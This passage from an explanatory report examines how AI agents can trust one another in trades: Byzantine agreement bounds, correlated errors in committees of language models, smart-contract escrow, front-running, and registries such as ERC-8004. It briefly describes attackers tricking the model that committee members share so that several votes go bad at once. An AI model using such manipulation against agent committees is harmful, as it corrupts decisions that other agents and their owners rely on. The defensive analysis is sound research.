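Two honest notaries have now reached opposite decisions, which could cost B its 13 just as conflicting certificates from a single manager would.

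Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, but Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains*, presents a proof that rules out every protocol, however many rounds of messages it uses. Suppose a protocol worked, and two copies of each notary's program ran in a ring, in the order P, Q, R, P, Q, R. The first P is told to announce "abort" and the second to announce "commit". Any two neighbours in the ring receive exactly what they would receive if they were both honest and the third notary were a cheat simulating the other four programs, so they must behave correctly. The first Q sits next to the P that announces "abort", so it must abort. The first R sits next to the P that announces "commit", so it must commit. But this Q and this R are also neighbours, so they must agree, and no protocol can satisfy all three demands.

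Adding members does not help if a third of them are dishonest. If nine notaries could tolerate three cheats, then P, Q and R could each run three of the nine and so tolerate one cheat among themselves, which is impossible. Four notaries, P, Q, R and S, can tolerate one cheat. P sends its decision to Q, R and S, who pass it on to one another, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If P is honest and S lies, Q and R each hold two true versions and one false one. If P is the cheat, the other three are honest and hold the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

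Signatures change the result because R can no longer claim that P said "abort" unless P signed it. If P signs two conflicting orders, Q and R can discover this by comparing them and follow an agreed default. Lamport and colleagues prove that honest members can then agree no matter how many of the others are dishonest. But Q and R must have time to compare. If messages may take arbitrarily long, neither can wait forever for the other, which might be a cheat that stays silent. P can then send each of them a different signed order, and both may act before they hear from each other. This is why more than two-thirds of the notaries in a chain of escrows must be honest, even if they sign everything. Halpern notes that, with no limit on delays, a single crash can defeat any protocol that does not use randomness.

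The ring argument also requires one cheat to do the work of four programs. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) points out that proof of work can prevent this. Proof of work requires every valid message to include the solution to a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, so a cheat with a third of the computing power cannot imitate everyone else. Agreement may then be possible without a list of members or their keys, and an attacker gains nothing from creating false identities without also adding computing power.

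### Committees whose members fail together

A committee of seven can tolerate two dishonest members. If three of the seven run on the same model, one message that tricks the model produces three bad votes. If one company operates three of them, its owner or a hacker with its passwords could also produce three bad votes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes the classical theory as assuming that members fail independently, and considers this assumption unsafe for committees of language models. The proofs require only that fewer than a third of members fail, whatever the cause, but independence is the usual reason for expecting so few failures.

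When a committee votes on a matter of judgement, such as whether A's results meet the contract, similar members add less than their number suggests, as with vouchers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, measures this effect by how much the share of wrong votes varies. On that measure, n members whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

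A bigger committee may not solve the problem. Suppose each member approves 10% of bad results. If seven members judge independently, a majority approves about 0.3% of bad results. Now suppose that half the time all the members share one judgement, and the rest of the time they judge independently. The correlation ρ between any two members' judgements is then 0.5, and the committee approves at least 5% of bad results, however many members it has. The survey proves that size alone cannot guarantee an error rate below ρ times that of a single member.

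Choosing committee members from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Errors were more alike when two models had the same provider or architecture, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the models' common flaws, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Committee members that check a file against a specification should share fewer errors of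 that sort.

Software engineers ran into the same problem when they had separate teams write several versions of one program. The versions could still fail together, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) warns that AI agents with different names, providers and prompts can too. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) adds that even unrelated models may rely on the same database or tool.

A and C can at least check whether a third or more of the votes depend on any one model, owner or data source. A committee of seven that uses only three models must fail this test, because at least three members will share a model. With four models, the committee can pass if no more than two members share any one model.

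### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a ledger maintained by a committee, often a very large one. Each member keeps a copy of the program and its balance, and carries out the same steps in the same order. C could buy A's results through such a contract as follows.

1. A encrypts the results and sends C the file. A and C then publish a program that contains the hash of the decryption key.
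2. C transfers 13 to the program's account. From then on, only the program can move the money.
3. A sends the key to the program before a deadline.
4. The program computes the key's hash. If it matches, the program pays A the 13.
5. C reads the key from the ledger and opens the file.
6. If no valid key has arrived by the deadline, C can have the program return the 13.

The deposit in step 2 ensures that the money is available, which C's signature could not do. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), which describes an airline's agent booking hotel rooms, points out that neither permission to buy nor a signed message shows that the buyer still has the money. In its design, the airline's system reserves the most it could owe before accepting an offer.

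The program can read its own balance, the time on the ledger, the state of other contracts, and any message or signature it receives. Like any escrow, it can't determine whether the file contains the right results. ETHGlobal's *Ascertainty*, a demonstration from a 2026 hackathon, avoids much of this problem by paying only for things a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs. A buyer deposits a bounty along with the exact theorem, the version of the proof-checking software, the permitted axioms and a deadline. An AI agent runs its proof through the checker and submits an attestation. After a short period for challenges, anyone can trigger the payment. Few purchases can be tested this precisely, so most contracts still depend on outside reports.

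A contract can hold money, so it can offer payments as well as recommend actions. In the game about message formats, Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest a mediator that promises a bonus of 8 to whichever side uses ordinary language when the other does not. Each side then does best to use ordinary language whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator never pays. A and C could put the 8 into a contract instead. They would have no reason to mismatch on purpose to collect it, because the bonus minus their losses would total 4, compared with 8 if they match. But the contract would need information about which format each had used, and C would prefer a contract that favoured the structured format.

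### Who orders the transactions

The members of a ledger must agree on the order of transactions as well as their content. The block producer, which arranges each batch of transactions, can often read them before they take effect. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how a block producer can profit by simulating what the waiting transactions will do, then inserting one of its own just before another party's (front-running) or just after it (back-running). Suppose A's contract offers computing time at 13, and C submits an order to buy at any price up to 16. The block producer could buy at 13 and sell to C at 15.9. A still gains 3, but C's gain falls from 3 to 0.1, and the block producer takes the other 2.9. Sun and colleagues put the incentives ledgers have faced at several million to billions of dollars.

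A mediator that supplies random signals can also sell favourable ones. In another of their examples, two drivers meet at a junction and follow a shared signal. Each expects a payoff of 4.33, but one who drives fast while the other stops gets 7. A driver would therefore pay up to 2.67 for a favourable signal, and the other driver couldn't prove it was rigged, because a fair signal sometimes gives the same result.

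Contracts can also affect how agents share the gain from a trade. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, show that a player who alone has a contract is a Stackelberg leader, who commits first and leaves the others to respond. If C publishes a contract that pays 10.1 for the computing time, and has bound itself never to pay more, A can accept and gain 0.1 or refuse and gain nothing. If A accepts, C keeps 5.9 of the total gain of 6. A would accept only if it were at least 99% sure that the contract would pay. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one learning agent came to propose contracts that gave it nearly the whole surplus. They expect deployed agents to compete to be the leader, perhaps by flooding the network so that the others' commitments don't arrive.

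A could answer with a contract that reacts to C's, but who has the advantage then depends on which contract can respond to the other. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that when players have hidden information, each additional contract makes the equilibrium harder to compute. Agents that cannot compute it might deploy contracts whose combined effect none of them intended.

Sun and colleagues observe that most commitment devices in use rely on monitoring and penalties, because proving cryptographically that a commitment has been kept takes a lot of computation. Penalties fail when a rare opportunity to cheat is worth far more than the deposit the cheater would lose, as in April 2023, when someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million. Even with proofs, an agent can feed false information to a contract that runs perfectly. Sun and colleagues still favour decentralised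 devices over a single powerful mediator, and want researchers to test AI agents on them with real incentives.

Some designs from 2025 and 2026 try to stop anyone from reading the inputs early. Aronoff and Townsend (2025), in *A Smart-Contract to Resolve Multiple Equilibrium in an Intermediated Repo Trade*, consider two dealers who arrange a short-term secured loan between clients. The dealers can fail to trade even when both would profit, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In their design, each dealer sends a smart contract its clients' terms and the smallest margin it will accept. The contract picks the trade with the largest joint profit, provided that both dealers get at least their minimum margins. Special hardware and cryptography keep the reports secret. Once both dealers agree to use the contract, neither can profit by reading the other's report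 and responding to it. Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria*, study contracts for games in which each player must see only its own recommended move, which is difficult on a ledger that everyone can read.

Such designs reduce what a block producer can learn, but if they rely on secure hardware, the dealers have to trust its maker. They also don't protect agents that still submit readable orders to an ordinary public ledger.

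### A machine-checked agreement between opaque agents

Language models cannot usually read one another well enough to use Tennenholtz's conditional programs. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, 2026) proposes that agents make binding declarations instead. It concerns stag hunts, games in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate but risky if they might not. Suppose A and C can each invest in a joint project. If both invest, each gains 4. If only one invests, it gains nothing and the other gains 3. If neither invests, each gains 2. Investing is worthwhile only if the other agent is at least two-thirds likely to invest, so two agents that know nothing about each other may both hold back.

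In Ondras's scheme, each agent declares "cooperate" or "defect" to a wrapper, a program that enforces the result. Under the simplest rule, everyone cooperates if all have declared "cooperate", and otherwise everyone defects. If C declares "defect", A gets 2 whatever it declares. If C declares "cooperate", A gets 4 by declaring "cooperate" and 2 by declaring "defect". Declaring "cooperate" is therefore never worse than declaring "defect" and sometimes better. Ondras proves this for every two-player stag hunt and for a class of games with more players. Mutual defection can remain an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium for which no other outcome is better for everyone.

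The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A companion paper, *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, confirms that all 56 of its declarations rest on Lean's standard axioms. It also isolates the proof's one trust assumption, that an outside source, called an oracle, truthfully reports what each agent intends. The code includes an oracle that meets this condition and one that does not.

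Nearly all of the practical difficulty lies in that assumption and in making the declarations binding. If a wrapper could bind A and C, the simple rule would work even for their trade in computing time, because C would gain nothing by declaring "defect", whereas without the wrapper it gains 16 by cheating. But the theorem doesn't cover how to make C pay next week or how to find a truthful oracle. Ondras only sketches how secure hardware and digital credentials might help.

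*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the same kind of checking to agents that can read one another's code. Its proofs run to about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote over about two months. Before choosing a move, some of the programs it studies search for a short proof of what the other program will do, so they need no oracle to report this. There must still be a way to confirm that the program each one has read is the one that will run.

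## The cost in checks, messages and time

The trade in computing time creates a surplus of 6, so it is not worth making if making it safe costs more than that. Leskelä expects that where trust passes easily between agents, the costs of communicating within a network "could stay reasonably manageable". These costs come from establishing links, finding a chain, passing messages along it and, for some purposes, getting a group to agree even though some of its members lie. The examples below use a population of 1,000 agents.

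### Establishing the links

If it takes one check to establish a link between two agents, linking every pair in a group of 1,000 agents would take 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 checks. A central verifier would need only about 1,000, one for each agent.

A network of intermediaries falls between these extremes. If every agent has d links, an agent can reach d others directly, at most d(d − 1) more in two steps, because each of those d agents has d − 1 other links, and at most another d(d − 1)² in three. Counting the agent itself, chains of up to two links cover at most 1 + d² agents, which is 962 when d is 31 and 1,025 when d is 32. Connecting every pair of 1,000 agents by at most two links therefore takes at least 32 links per agent, or 16,000 in all, since each link has two ends. Chains of up to three links cover at most 911 agents when d is 10 and 1,222 when d is 11, so they need at least 11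 links per agent, or 5,500 in all.

A real network would probably need more links, because chains overlap. A known mathematical pattern connects every pair of 993 agents through at most two links, with no agent having more than 32. If the agents instead chose their partners at random, with 32 links each, about 35% of pairs would have no chain of one or two links. Each agent would need about 115 random links, or some 57,000 in all, before the expected number of such pairs fell below one.

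The 5,500-link network takes less work, but it may not support the trade. At a price of 13, A can trade through two links of reliability 0.9 but not through three. Three links of 0.92 would be just reliable enough, with a combined reliability of 0.78. By the earlier calculation, B needs 29 kept promises in a row to be fairly confident that an agent's reliability is above 0.9, and 36 for 0.92. If each link rests on one such record, improving the links takes fewer kept promises than adding more links: 198,000 for the sparser network, compared with 464,000 for the denser one.

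Unequal networks need even fewer links. If one agent is linked to all 999 others, every pair has a chain of at most two links, but this agent is effectively a central verifier. Five such hubs would need 4,985 links. A and C could then avoid a hub that lied or charged too much, but all trade would still depend on five agents, each of which would have to check the other 999.

Many of the links in Leskelä's scheme already exist, but they tend to cluster. Suppose the 1,000 agents belong to 20 families of 50, each family uses one developer's components, and every agent is linked to every other member of its family. That makes 24,500 links, but none between families. Adding one link between each pair of families, 190 in all, would connect any two agents through at most three links. If links within a family are worth 0.97 and links between families 0.9, A can expect payment with a probability of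 about 0.85, which is enough for it to trade.

Leskelä's claim holds up well under these assumptions, because agents need only 190 new links. But all trade between any two families depends on one pair of agents.

### Finding a chain

A and C still have to find the agents that connect them. In the denser network, A can ask each of its 32 partners whether it has a link with C, which takes 64 messages including replies. In the sparser one, A would ask its 11 partners, and each would ask 10 others, which takes up to 242 messages including replies. Computers can exchange this many short messages in seconds at almost no cost.

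The loss of privacy may matter more. When A asks its question, 32 agents learn that A is thinking of dealing with C, and one of them may be a rival and make C a better offer. A also learns from the answers which agents trust C. A public directory of links would reduce the search to a single lookup, but Christianson expects agents to be reluctant to disclose whom they trust. The directory would also help attackers work out which intermediaries carry the most trade and are most worth bribing or hacking.

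A and C could limit what they disclose by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the names that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. If B is the only agent on both lists, A and C learn only that they have B in common. C could cheat by putting all 1,000 names on its list, which would reveal all of A's partners. To prevent this, A could require a credential for each name, signed by the agent it names, but this takes more computation. The method also finds only chains of two links.

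### Getting messages past dishonest intermediaries

Agents can usually send each other data over the internet. But if agent A has no reliable copy of agent C's public key, it cannot tell C's messages from an impostor's. A then has to receive C's messages through intermediaries it can identify, some of which may alter the messages.

Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, showed that if up to t agents may be dishonest and nobody signs messages, every two agents without a direct link need at least 2t + 1 separate chains between them, with no intermediary in common. (The dishonest agents must also make up less than a third of the population, as in a committee.) Suppose t is 1 and only two chains join A and C, one through B and one through D. If B reports that C offers 13 and D reports that C offers 12, A cannot tell which of them is lying. Questioning them further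 does not help, because the liar can say whatever an honest agent would say in its place. With a third chain, the two honest reports outnumber the false one. The same argument works for larger t, because if only 2t intermediaries connect A and C, either half of them could be the dishonest ones.

*Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Incomplete Networks* (2020) proves that randomised protocols still require 2t + 1 chains when message delays have no known limit.

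Signatures lower the number of chains needed to t + 1. A dishonest relay can withhold a signed message but cannot change it, so one honest chain is enough. Lamport and colleagues give a more general condition, that the honest agents must form a connected network among themselves. To check the signatures, A needs C's public key, which it can get through 2t + 1 chains or from a certificate authority it trusts. It can then use t + 1 chains for later messages.

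Short chains make this redundancy expensive. An agent with d links has at most d(d − 1) chains of two links, which it has to divide among the 999 − d agents that it has no direct link with. If it needs s separate chains to each of them, d(d − 1) must be at least s(999 − d). This gives the following minimums for 1,000 agents:

| Dishonest agents tolerated | Two-link chains per pair | Links per agent in an even network | Links in all | Links in all if hubs supply the chains |
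|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 32 | 16,000 | 999 |
| 1, with signatures | 2 | 45 | 22,500 | 1,997 |
| 1, without signatures | 3 | 54 | 27,000 | 2,994 |
| 10, with signatures | 11 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,934 |
| 10, without signatures | 21 | 136 | 68,000 | 20,769 |

Tolerating ten dishonest agents, or 1% of the population, roughly triples or quadruples the number of links in an even network. The figures allow for the ten being anywhere in the network. *Improved Connectivity Condition for Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015) shows that fewer chains are enough if the dishonest agents do not form a majority in any minimal group whose removal would split the network. Ten dishonest agents scattered at random would rarely outvote the honest ones between A and C, but A cannot safely assume random placement, because an agent that wants to cheat has a good reason to become an intermediary.

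Dolev also shows that agents don't need a map of the network. The sender passes its message to all its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Each relay adds the name of the neighbour that sent it the message, so a dishonest relay can invent the earlier part of the route but cannot hide its own name. A accepts a message when t + 1 copies arrive by routes with no relay in common, because t dishonest agents cannot fake that many. Dolev studied only whether agreement was possible, and the method can take an enormous number of messages. With 32 links per agent, there could be 32 × 31 × 31 × 31 = 953,312 copies of one message by the fourth step. Each copy also lists agents and their neighbours, which exposes much of the network's structure, and agents might want to keep that private.

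### Reaching agreement

A and C don't need a group decision if they have a common escrow. But if the 1,000 agents keep a shared list of defaulters, they need to decide as a group who is on it, because a dishonest agent might tell some of them that C has defaulted and others that it has paid.

Dolev and Reischuk (1982), in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, proved that the honest agents must sometimes send at least (1 + t/2)² messages, even if they sign everything. The proof compares two cases. In one, an honest sender announces "default". A group of 1 + t/2 agents is dishonest, but only mildly so. Each of them ignores the first t/2 messages it receives from outside the group and sends nothing to the other members. The proof chooses members that would not settle on "default" if they received no messages at all. (If there are too few of these, it uses the announcement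 "paid" instead.)

Suppose that one member, P, receives no more than t/2 messages from outside the group. In the other case, P is honest, and the agents that would have written to it are dishonest and send it nothing. The remaining honest agents cannot tell the two cases apart, so they settle on "default" in both. P receives no messages and does not settle on "default". To prevent this disagreement, each of the 1 + t/2 members must receive at least 1 + t/2 messages, for a total of at least (1 + t/2)² messages.

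Without signatures, n agents need at least n(t + 1)/4 messages if up to t of them may be dishonest, because an agent that communicates with only t others has no protection if all of them are dishonest and work together to deceive it. For 1,000 agents, of which up to 300 may be dishonest, the minimum is 22,801 messages with signatures and 75,250 without. If up to ten may be dishonest, the minimum is 500 with signatures and 2,750 without.

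Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) proved in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* that every version of Byzantine agreement, including easier ones, needs at least t²/32 messages in the worst case, where t is the maximum number of faulty agents the protocol must tolerate. The only exceptions are versions in which the agents could settle on a valid answer without communicating. The bound holds even if the faulty agents never lie and only lose messages.

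Agreement also takes time. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, proved that if up to t agents may be dishonest, no protocol can guarantee agreement within t rounds, whatever messages the agents send. If the agents stopped after t rounds, the dishonest ones could pass a signed message among themselves and show it to a single honest agent in the last round, too late for that agent to tell the others. One more round solves this, because a message with t + 1 signatures must have passed through an honest agent, which has already sent it to everyone.

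To rule out protocols with only t rounds, Dolev and Strong start with a run in which the sender announces one value, then change one message at a time until the sender announces another. They can arrange each change so that at least one honest agent does not notice it. The outcome therefore has to stay the same throughout, which contradicts the requirement that an honest sender's value decide it.

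With the message delays in the escrow example, a round takes 11 seconds, so 301 rounds take 55 minutes. This is a worst case. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) points out that an attacker has to take over agents gradually to make a run last that long.

The earliest protocols needed far more messages. With n agents and t traitors, those of Lamport and colleagues can use (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − t − 1) messages, which is about 994 million for 1,000 agents and only two traitors. Dolev and Strong let each agent relay at most two messages to any other agent, which limits the total to about two million.

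Letting a few agents decide for the rest takes even fewer messages. In one of Dolev and Reischuk's algorithms, 21 agents, up to ten of them dishonest, agree in 12 rounds with at most 220 messages. Another takes 33 rounds and at most 550 messages, but gives each honest member a statement signed by at least ten others, which it can show to anyone outside the group. The other 979 agents don't have to take part, but they must trust that most of the 21 are honest.

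### What newer protocols save

Randomised protocols can finish much sooner. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes a protocol that works even if just under half of the agents are dishonest. It takes an average of 10 rounds if the attacker chooses its targets in advance, or 16 if it chooses them during the run. The average amount of communication still grows with the square of the number of agents.

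A random committee can reduce communication as well. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 agents are dishonest and a trusted source of randomness picks 100 members. Dishonest agents will get at least half the seats in fewer than one in 100,000 draws. Each round in which all the members write to one another takes 9,900 messages, compared with 999,000 for the whole population. Telling the other 900 agents the result takes up to 90,000 more.

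Abraham, Chan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* that this fails if an attacker can wait to see who is on the committee and then corrupt its members. That is a realistic danger for AI agents, because an attacker may already know how to trick the model that some members run. Their protocol handles such attackers with far fewer than n² messages, but it requires everyone to know everyone else's public key. It also assumes that an attacker who takes over an agent cannot erase a message the agent has just sent. They prove that without some assumption of this sort, the expected number of messages again grows with the square of the number of dishonest agents.

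*Breaking the O(n^2) Bit Barrier* (2010) describes a protocol in which each agent sends a number of bits that grows roughly with the square root of n. It tolerates dishonesty in slightly less than a third of the agents but has a small chance of failing. *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (November 2026) uses a small committee to forward signatures, which guarantees agreement as long as at least one member is honest. If 300 of the 1,000 agents are dishonest, a random committee of ten would have no honest members in about one draw in 190,000.

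Other protocols save effort when few agents actually misbehave. *From Few to Many Faults* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the number of messages grows with n times the actual number of dishonest agents, and the number of rounds grows with that number alone. A group prepared for 300 dishonest agents therefore saves many messages and rounds if only three misbehave. The protocol needs public keys and some eventual limit on message delays. The paper proves that without such a limit, the expected number of messages can grow with t² even if nobody is dishonest.

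Agents in a trust network also have opinions about which others are honest. Dufay and Dzulfikar (2026), in *Predictions Can Only Help! Communication Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions*, show how these opinions can reduce the number of rounds. The number of rounds then grows with how many others each agent misjudges, say three of the 1,000, instead of with the number of dishonest agents. But opinions cannot lower the minimum number of messages. In earlier protocols of this kind, every agent sent its full list of opinions to every other agent, which for 1,000 agents takes about a billion bits and reveals the whole network of trust. Dufay and Dzulfikar's protocols avoid this exchange, so they use far less communication and probably disclose less.

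Much of the remaining communication goes to informing every agent of the outcome. *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (Lewis-Pye, 2026) proves that agents can settle an outcome with communication that grows only slightly faster than the number of agents, if a small fraction of the honest ones are allowed to end up with the wrong answer. A final exchange in which every agent messages every other corrects them, but it takes 999,000 messages for 1,000 agents. A single trade can usually skip this step because most agents do not need to know whether C has paid A. The step is harder to skip for a shared list of defaulters, because agents with the wrong answer might keep trading with a cheat.

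### Checking again after an update

None of these counts includes the work of keeping links up to date, which may be substantial even if the original links took no work to set up. When C's owner changes C's weights or instructions, every agent with a link to C has to consider whether its old evidence still applies. If all 1,000 agents are updated once a month, the 16,000-link network needs 32,000 new checks a month and the 5,500-link network needs 11,000, while a central verifier needs 1,000.

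Monthly updates would make some links impossible to maintain. If B deals with C once a week, it takes B more than six months to observe 29 kept promises, and by then C has changed six times. B could give some weight to the record of earlier versions, but it would have to judge how much each update altered. With attestation, B would at least learn quickly that C's program had changed. C's developer could save thousands of checks by testing each new version once and publishing the results, but all of C's partners would then have to trust the developer's report.

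Agents can also check one another less thoroughly. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), an agent attaches a few checkable claims to each proposal, and the other agent audits a random selection. The work of checking grows with the probability of an audit times the number of claims checked. If we ignore the effort of writing the claims, lying brings no expected gain when p(V + L) is at least V, where p is the chance of detection, V is the gain from an undetected lie and L is the loss if caught.

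The fewer claims A checks, the larger the deposit C has to put at risk. Suppose C could gain 16 from a lie that A doesn't catch. If C would lose a deposit of 16 when caught, A has to catch at least half of C's lies to make lying unprofitable. With a deposit of 144, catching a tenth is enough. If C makes four claims, one of them false, and A checks only one at random, A catches the lie at most a quarter of the time, so the deposit has to be at least 48.

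Bańka and Chudziak tested the idea with two agents based on GPT-4.1, one proposing financial trades and the other approving them. In borderline cases, approvals fell sharply when the proposer made no checkable claims. With such claims, the agents made more worthwhile trades, and bad approvals stayed rare at every audit rate. This is good evidence that checkable claims are useful, but weaker evidence that the audits deterred lying, since the approving agent also had instructions to reject most borderline proposals that lacked such claims.

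### When a deal covers the cost

The trade creates a surplus of 6 even if C defaults, because a default only moves money from A to C. But A and an honest C would together pay at most 3.53 to use the chain for verification, because A's expected gain is 0.53 with two links of 0.9 and a price of 13, and an honest C gains 3. C would have to bear most of the cost, perhaps by offering a higher price.

Suppose each check costs 1, and finding a chain, sending messages and doing the computation together cost 1 per deal. Each deal then leaves 2.53 to help pay for the 32,000 checks that follow a round of updates in the 16,000-link network. The agents need about 12,650 deals between updates, or roughly 13 per agent, counting only deals that would otherwise have failed. If all the sums in the trade were ten times larger and the costs stayed the same, about 930 deals would be enough.

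The price of a check matters as much. If the 6 is in dollars and each check is one of Solberg's 6.4-cent cryptographic proofs, 32,000 checks cost $2,048, which about 810 deals would cover. But such proofs cannot show whether an updated agent still keeps its promises, and finding that out could cost far more than a dollar.

The network needs 32 times as many checks after each round of updates as a central verifier, so it uses fewer resources only if each of the verifier's checks takes more than 32 times as many resources as one of the network's. This is quite possible for Leskelä's highly capable arbitrator, but much less likely for a verifier that only confirms which program an agent is running or whether a payment has arrived. For those jobs, a few hubs or a small committee would usually use fewer resources than an evenly spread network.

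## Registries, reputation and contracts in use among AI agents

If A has no chain of links to C, it can still read what C publishes about itself, check who authorized C to spend money, and look up what other agents have written about C. Three protocols that appeared in 2025 provide this information. They help strangers find one another, but a buyer that intends to cheat can obtain much of the same evidence as an honest one.

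### How agents introduce themselves

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents discover one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists its identity, skills and contact details. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, and that version 1.0 added signed cards to prevent impersonation. A signature shows who wrote the card, but the contents are still the agent's own account of itself. A2A also has no rules about whether a deal made through it is sound.

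Google, PayPal and others created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for agents that spend money on behalf of people. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a person authorised an agent to buy. A mandate can include a spending limit, a summary of the shopping cart and whether the person was present. It shows other agents that the person agreed to the purchase, but not whether the buying agent understood the person's wishes.

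The third protocol, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, is a proposed standard for public registries on a blockchain. An identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file much like an agent card. A reputation registry stores ratings. A validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. Validators with money at stake may repeat the job, or someone may supply a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation.

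Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare these protocols by sorting the possible grounds for trust into six kinds. Applied to the trade in computing time, they look like this:

| Kind of trust | What A relies on | Main weakness | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | C's description of itself | C can write anything | A2A agent cards |
| Brief | a credential, usually from a third party | the issuer may be careless or the credential out of date | AP2 mandates, web certificates in A2A |
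| Proof | a signature, attestation or cryptographic proof | a program can run correctly and still do harm | AP2 signatures, ERC-8004 validation |
| Stake | a deposit that a cheat would lose | someone has to detect the cheating, which may pay more than the deposit | ERC-8004 validation |
| Reputation | ratings from earlier partners | false identities and collusion | ERC-8004 ratings |
| Constraint | limits on what C is able to do | the limits may have gaps, and they make C less useful | A2A network controls, separation of roles in AP2 |

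Hu and Rong conclude that no single kind of evidence is enough, and recommend stronger evidence as the risk rises. An agent that only reads public data could rely on claims and briefs. One that makes small, reversible payments should also supply signed instructions and perhaps a small bond. For large transactions, they recommend proofs, along with stakes or insurance that match the worst possible loss, which is 10 in A's case. In the most dangerous cases, people should also approve the action. This advice is sensible, but Hu and Rong based it on a comparison of designs and earlier research, and did not test it on agents.

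None of the three protocols has a standard way for B to guarantee C's debt. AP2 leaves insurance and performance bonds to separate arrangements. In ERC-8004, a deposit backs a validator's check of completed work. This would help C if A delivered a bad computation, but it would not help A if C failed to pay.

### From a person to an agent to a sub-agent

C might also delegate the purchase. Suppose its owner, Dana, tells it to buy computing time for no more than 13, and C creates a sub-agent, S, to deal with A. Authority to act then passes from Dana to C to S in a chain of delegation, and A can check part of each step.

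1. Dana authorises C. A can check Dana's signature on the mandate and the spending limit, but not whether C has interpreted the instructions correctly.
2. C authorises S. A can check this if a login service that A trusts has issued S with a token, a digital pass that states what S may do for Dana. Without such a service, A may have only C's word that S belongs to C.
3. S makes A an offer. A can check that the token covers the offer. If S runs on secure hardware, A may also be able to check which program it is, but it usually cannot see what C told S to do.

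*A2A Trust* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, describes how Microsoft's login service handles the second step. An agent requests a token for another agent on the user's behalf, and the service checks the chain and issues a token with limited powers. This works because the service is a trusted third party. The draft argues that the method breaks down when agents delegate to one another, because they are short-lived, create new agents, and have no registry of the templates they come from. It finds that no current standard fully covers an agent's origins over several steps.

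Limiting each token also does not limit total spending. C could create two sub-agents and give each a valid token for 13. A and another seller would each see an offer within Dana's limit, but Dana would owe 26 in total. To prevent this, the payment system has to keep a running total or reserve the money before either seller accepts.

If the chain is sound, A has a person to pursue for the money. Hu and Rong count this clear line of responsibility among AP2's main strengths because it helps settle disputes. It may be more useful to A than any evidence about S, because Dana has assets and a court can make her pay. It helps less when the owner is anonymous or lives somewhere A cannot sue.

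The IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), another draft, would make agents in its top tier eligible for delegation chains and financial transactions. An agent could qualify for that tier by proving that its organisation controls a web domain, by appearing in a public log, or by combining a domain check with a blockchain signature. Like a certificate for a key, this evidence would help A work out where an agent came from, but not whether it pays its debts.

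### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

The ERC-8004 registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every event from the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains up to 13 May. They also fetched the files the entries pointed to, and gathered data on transaction fees and payments through x402, a system that lets agents pay within an ordinary web request. They found no validation registry operating on any of the three chains, so the strongest evidence in ERC-8004's design was not yet available.

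| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
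| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 12,000 (7%) of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. Even this may overstate how many were working, because the study's classification requires only that the file declare a service, though its abstract calls the services live. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file at all, and just 446 transactions created nearly half of the registrations. Across the three chains, 98,702 agents had a usable description, but they shared only 14,530 different texts, and 77% of these agents used one of the 50 most common.

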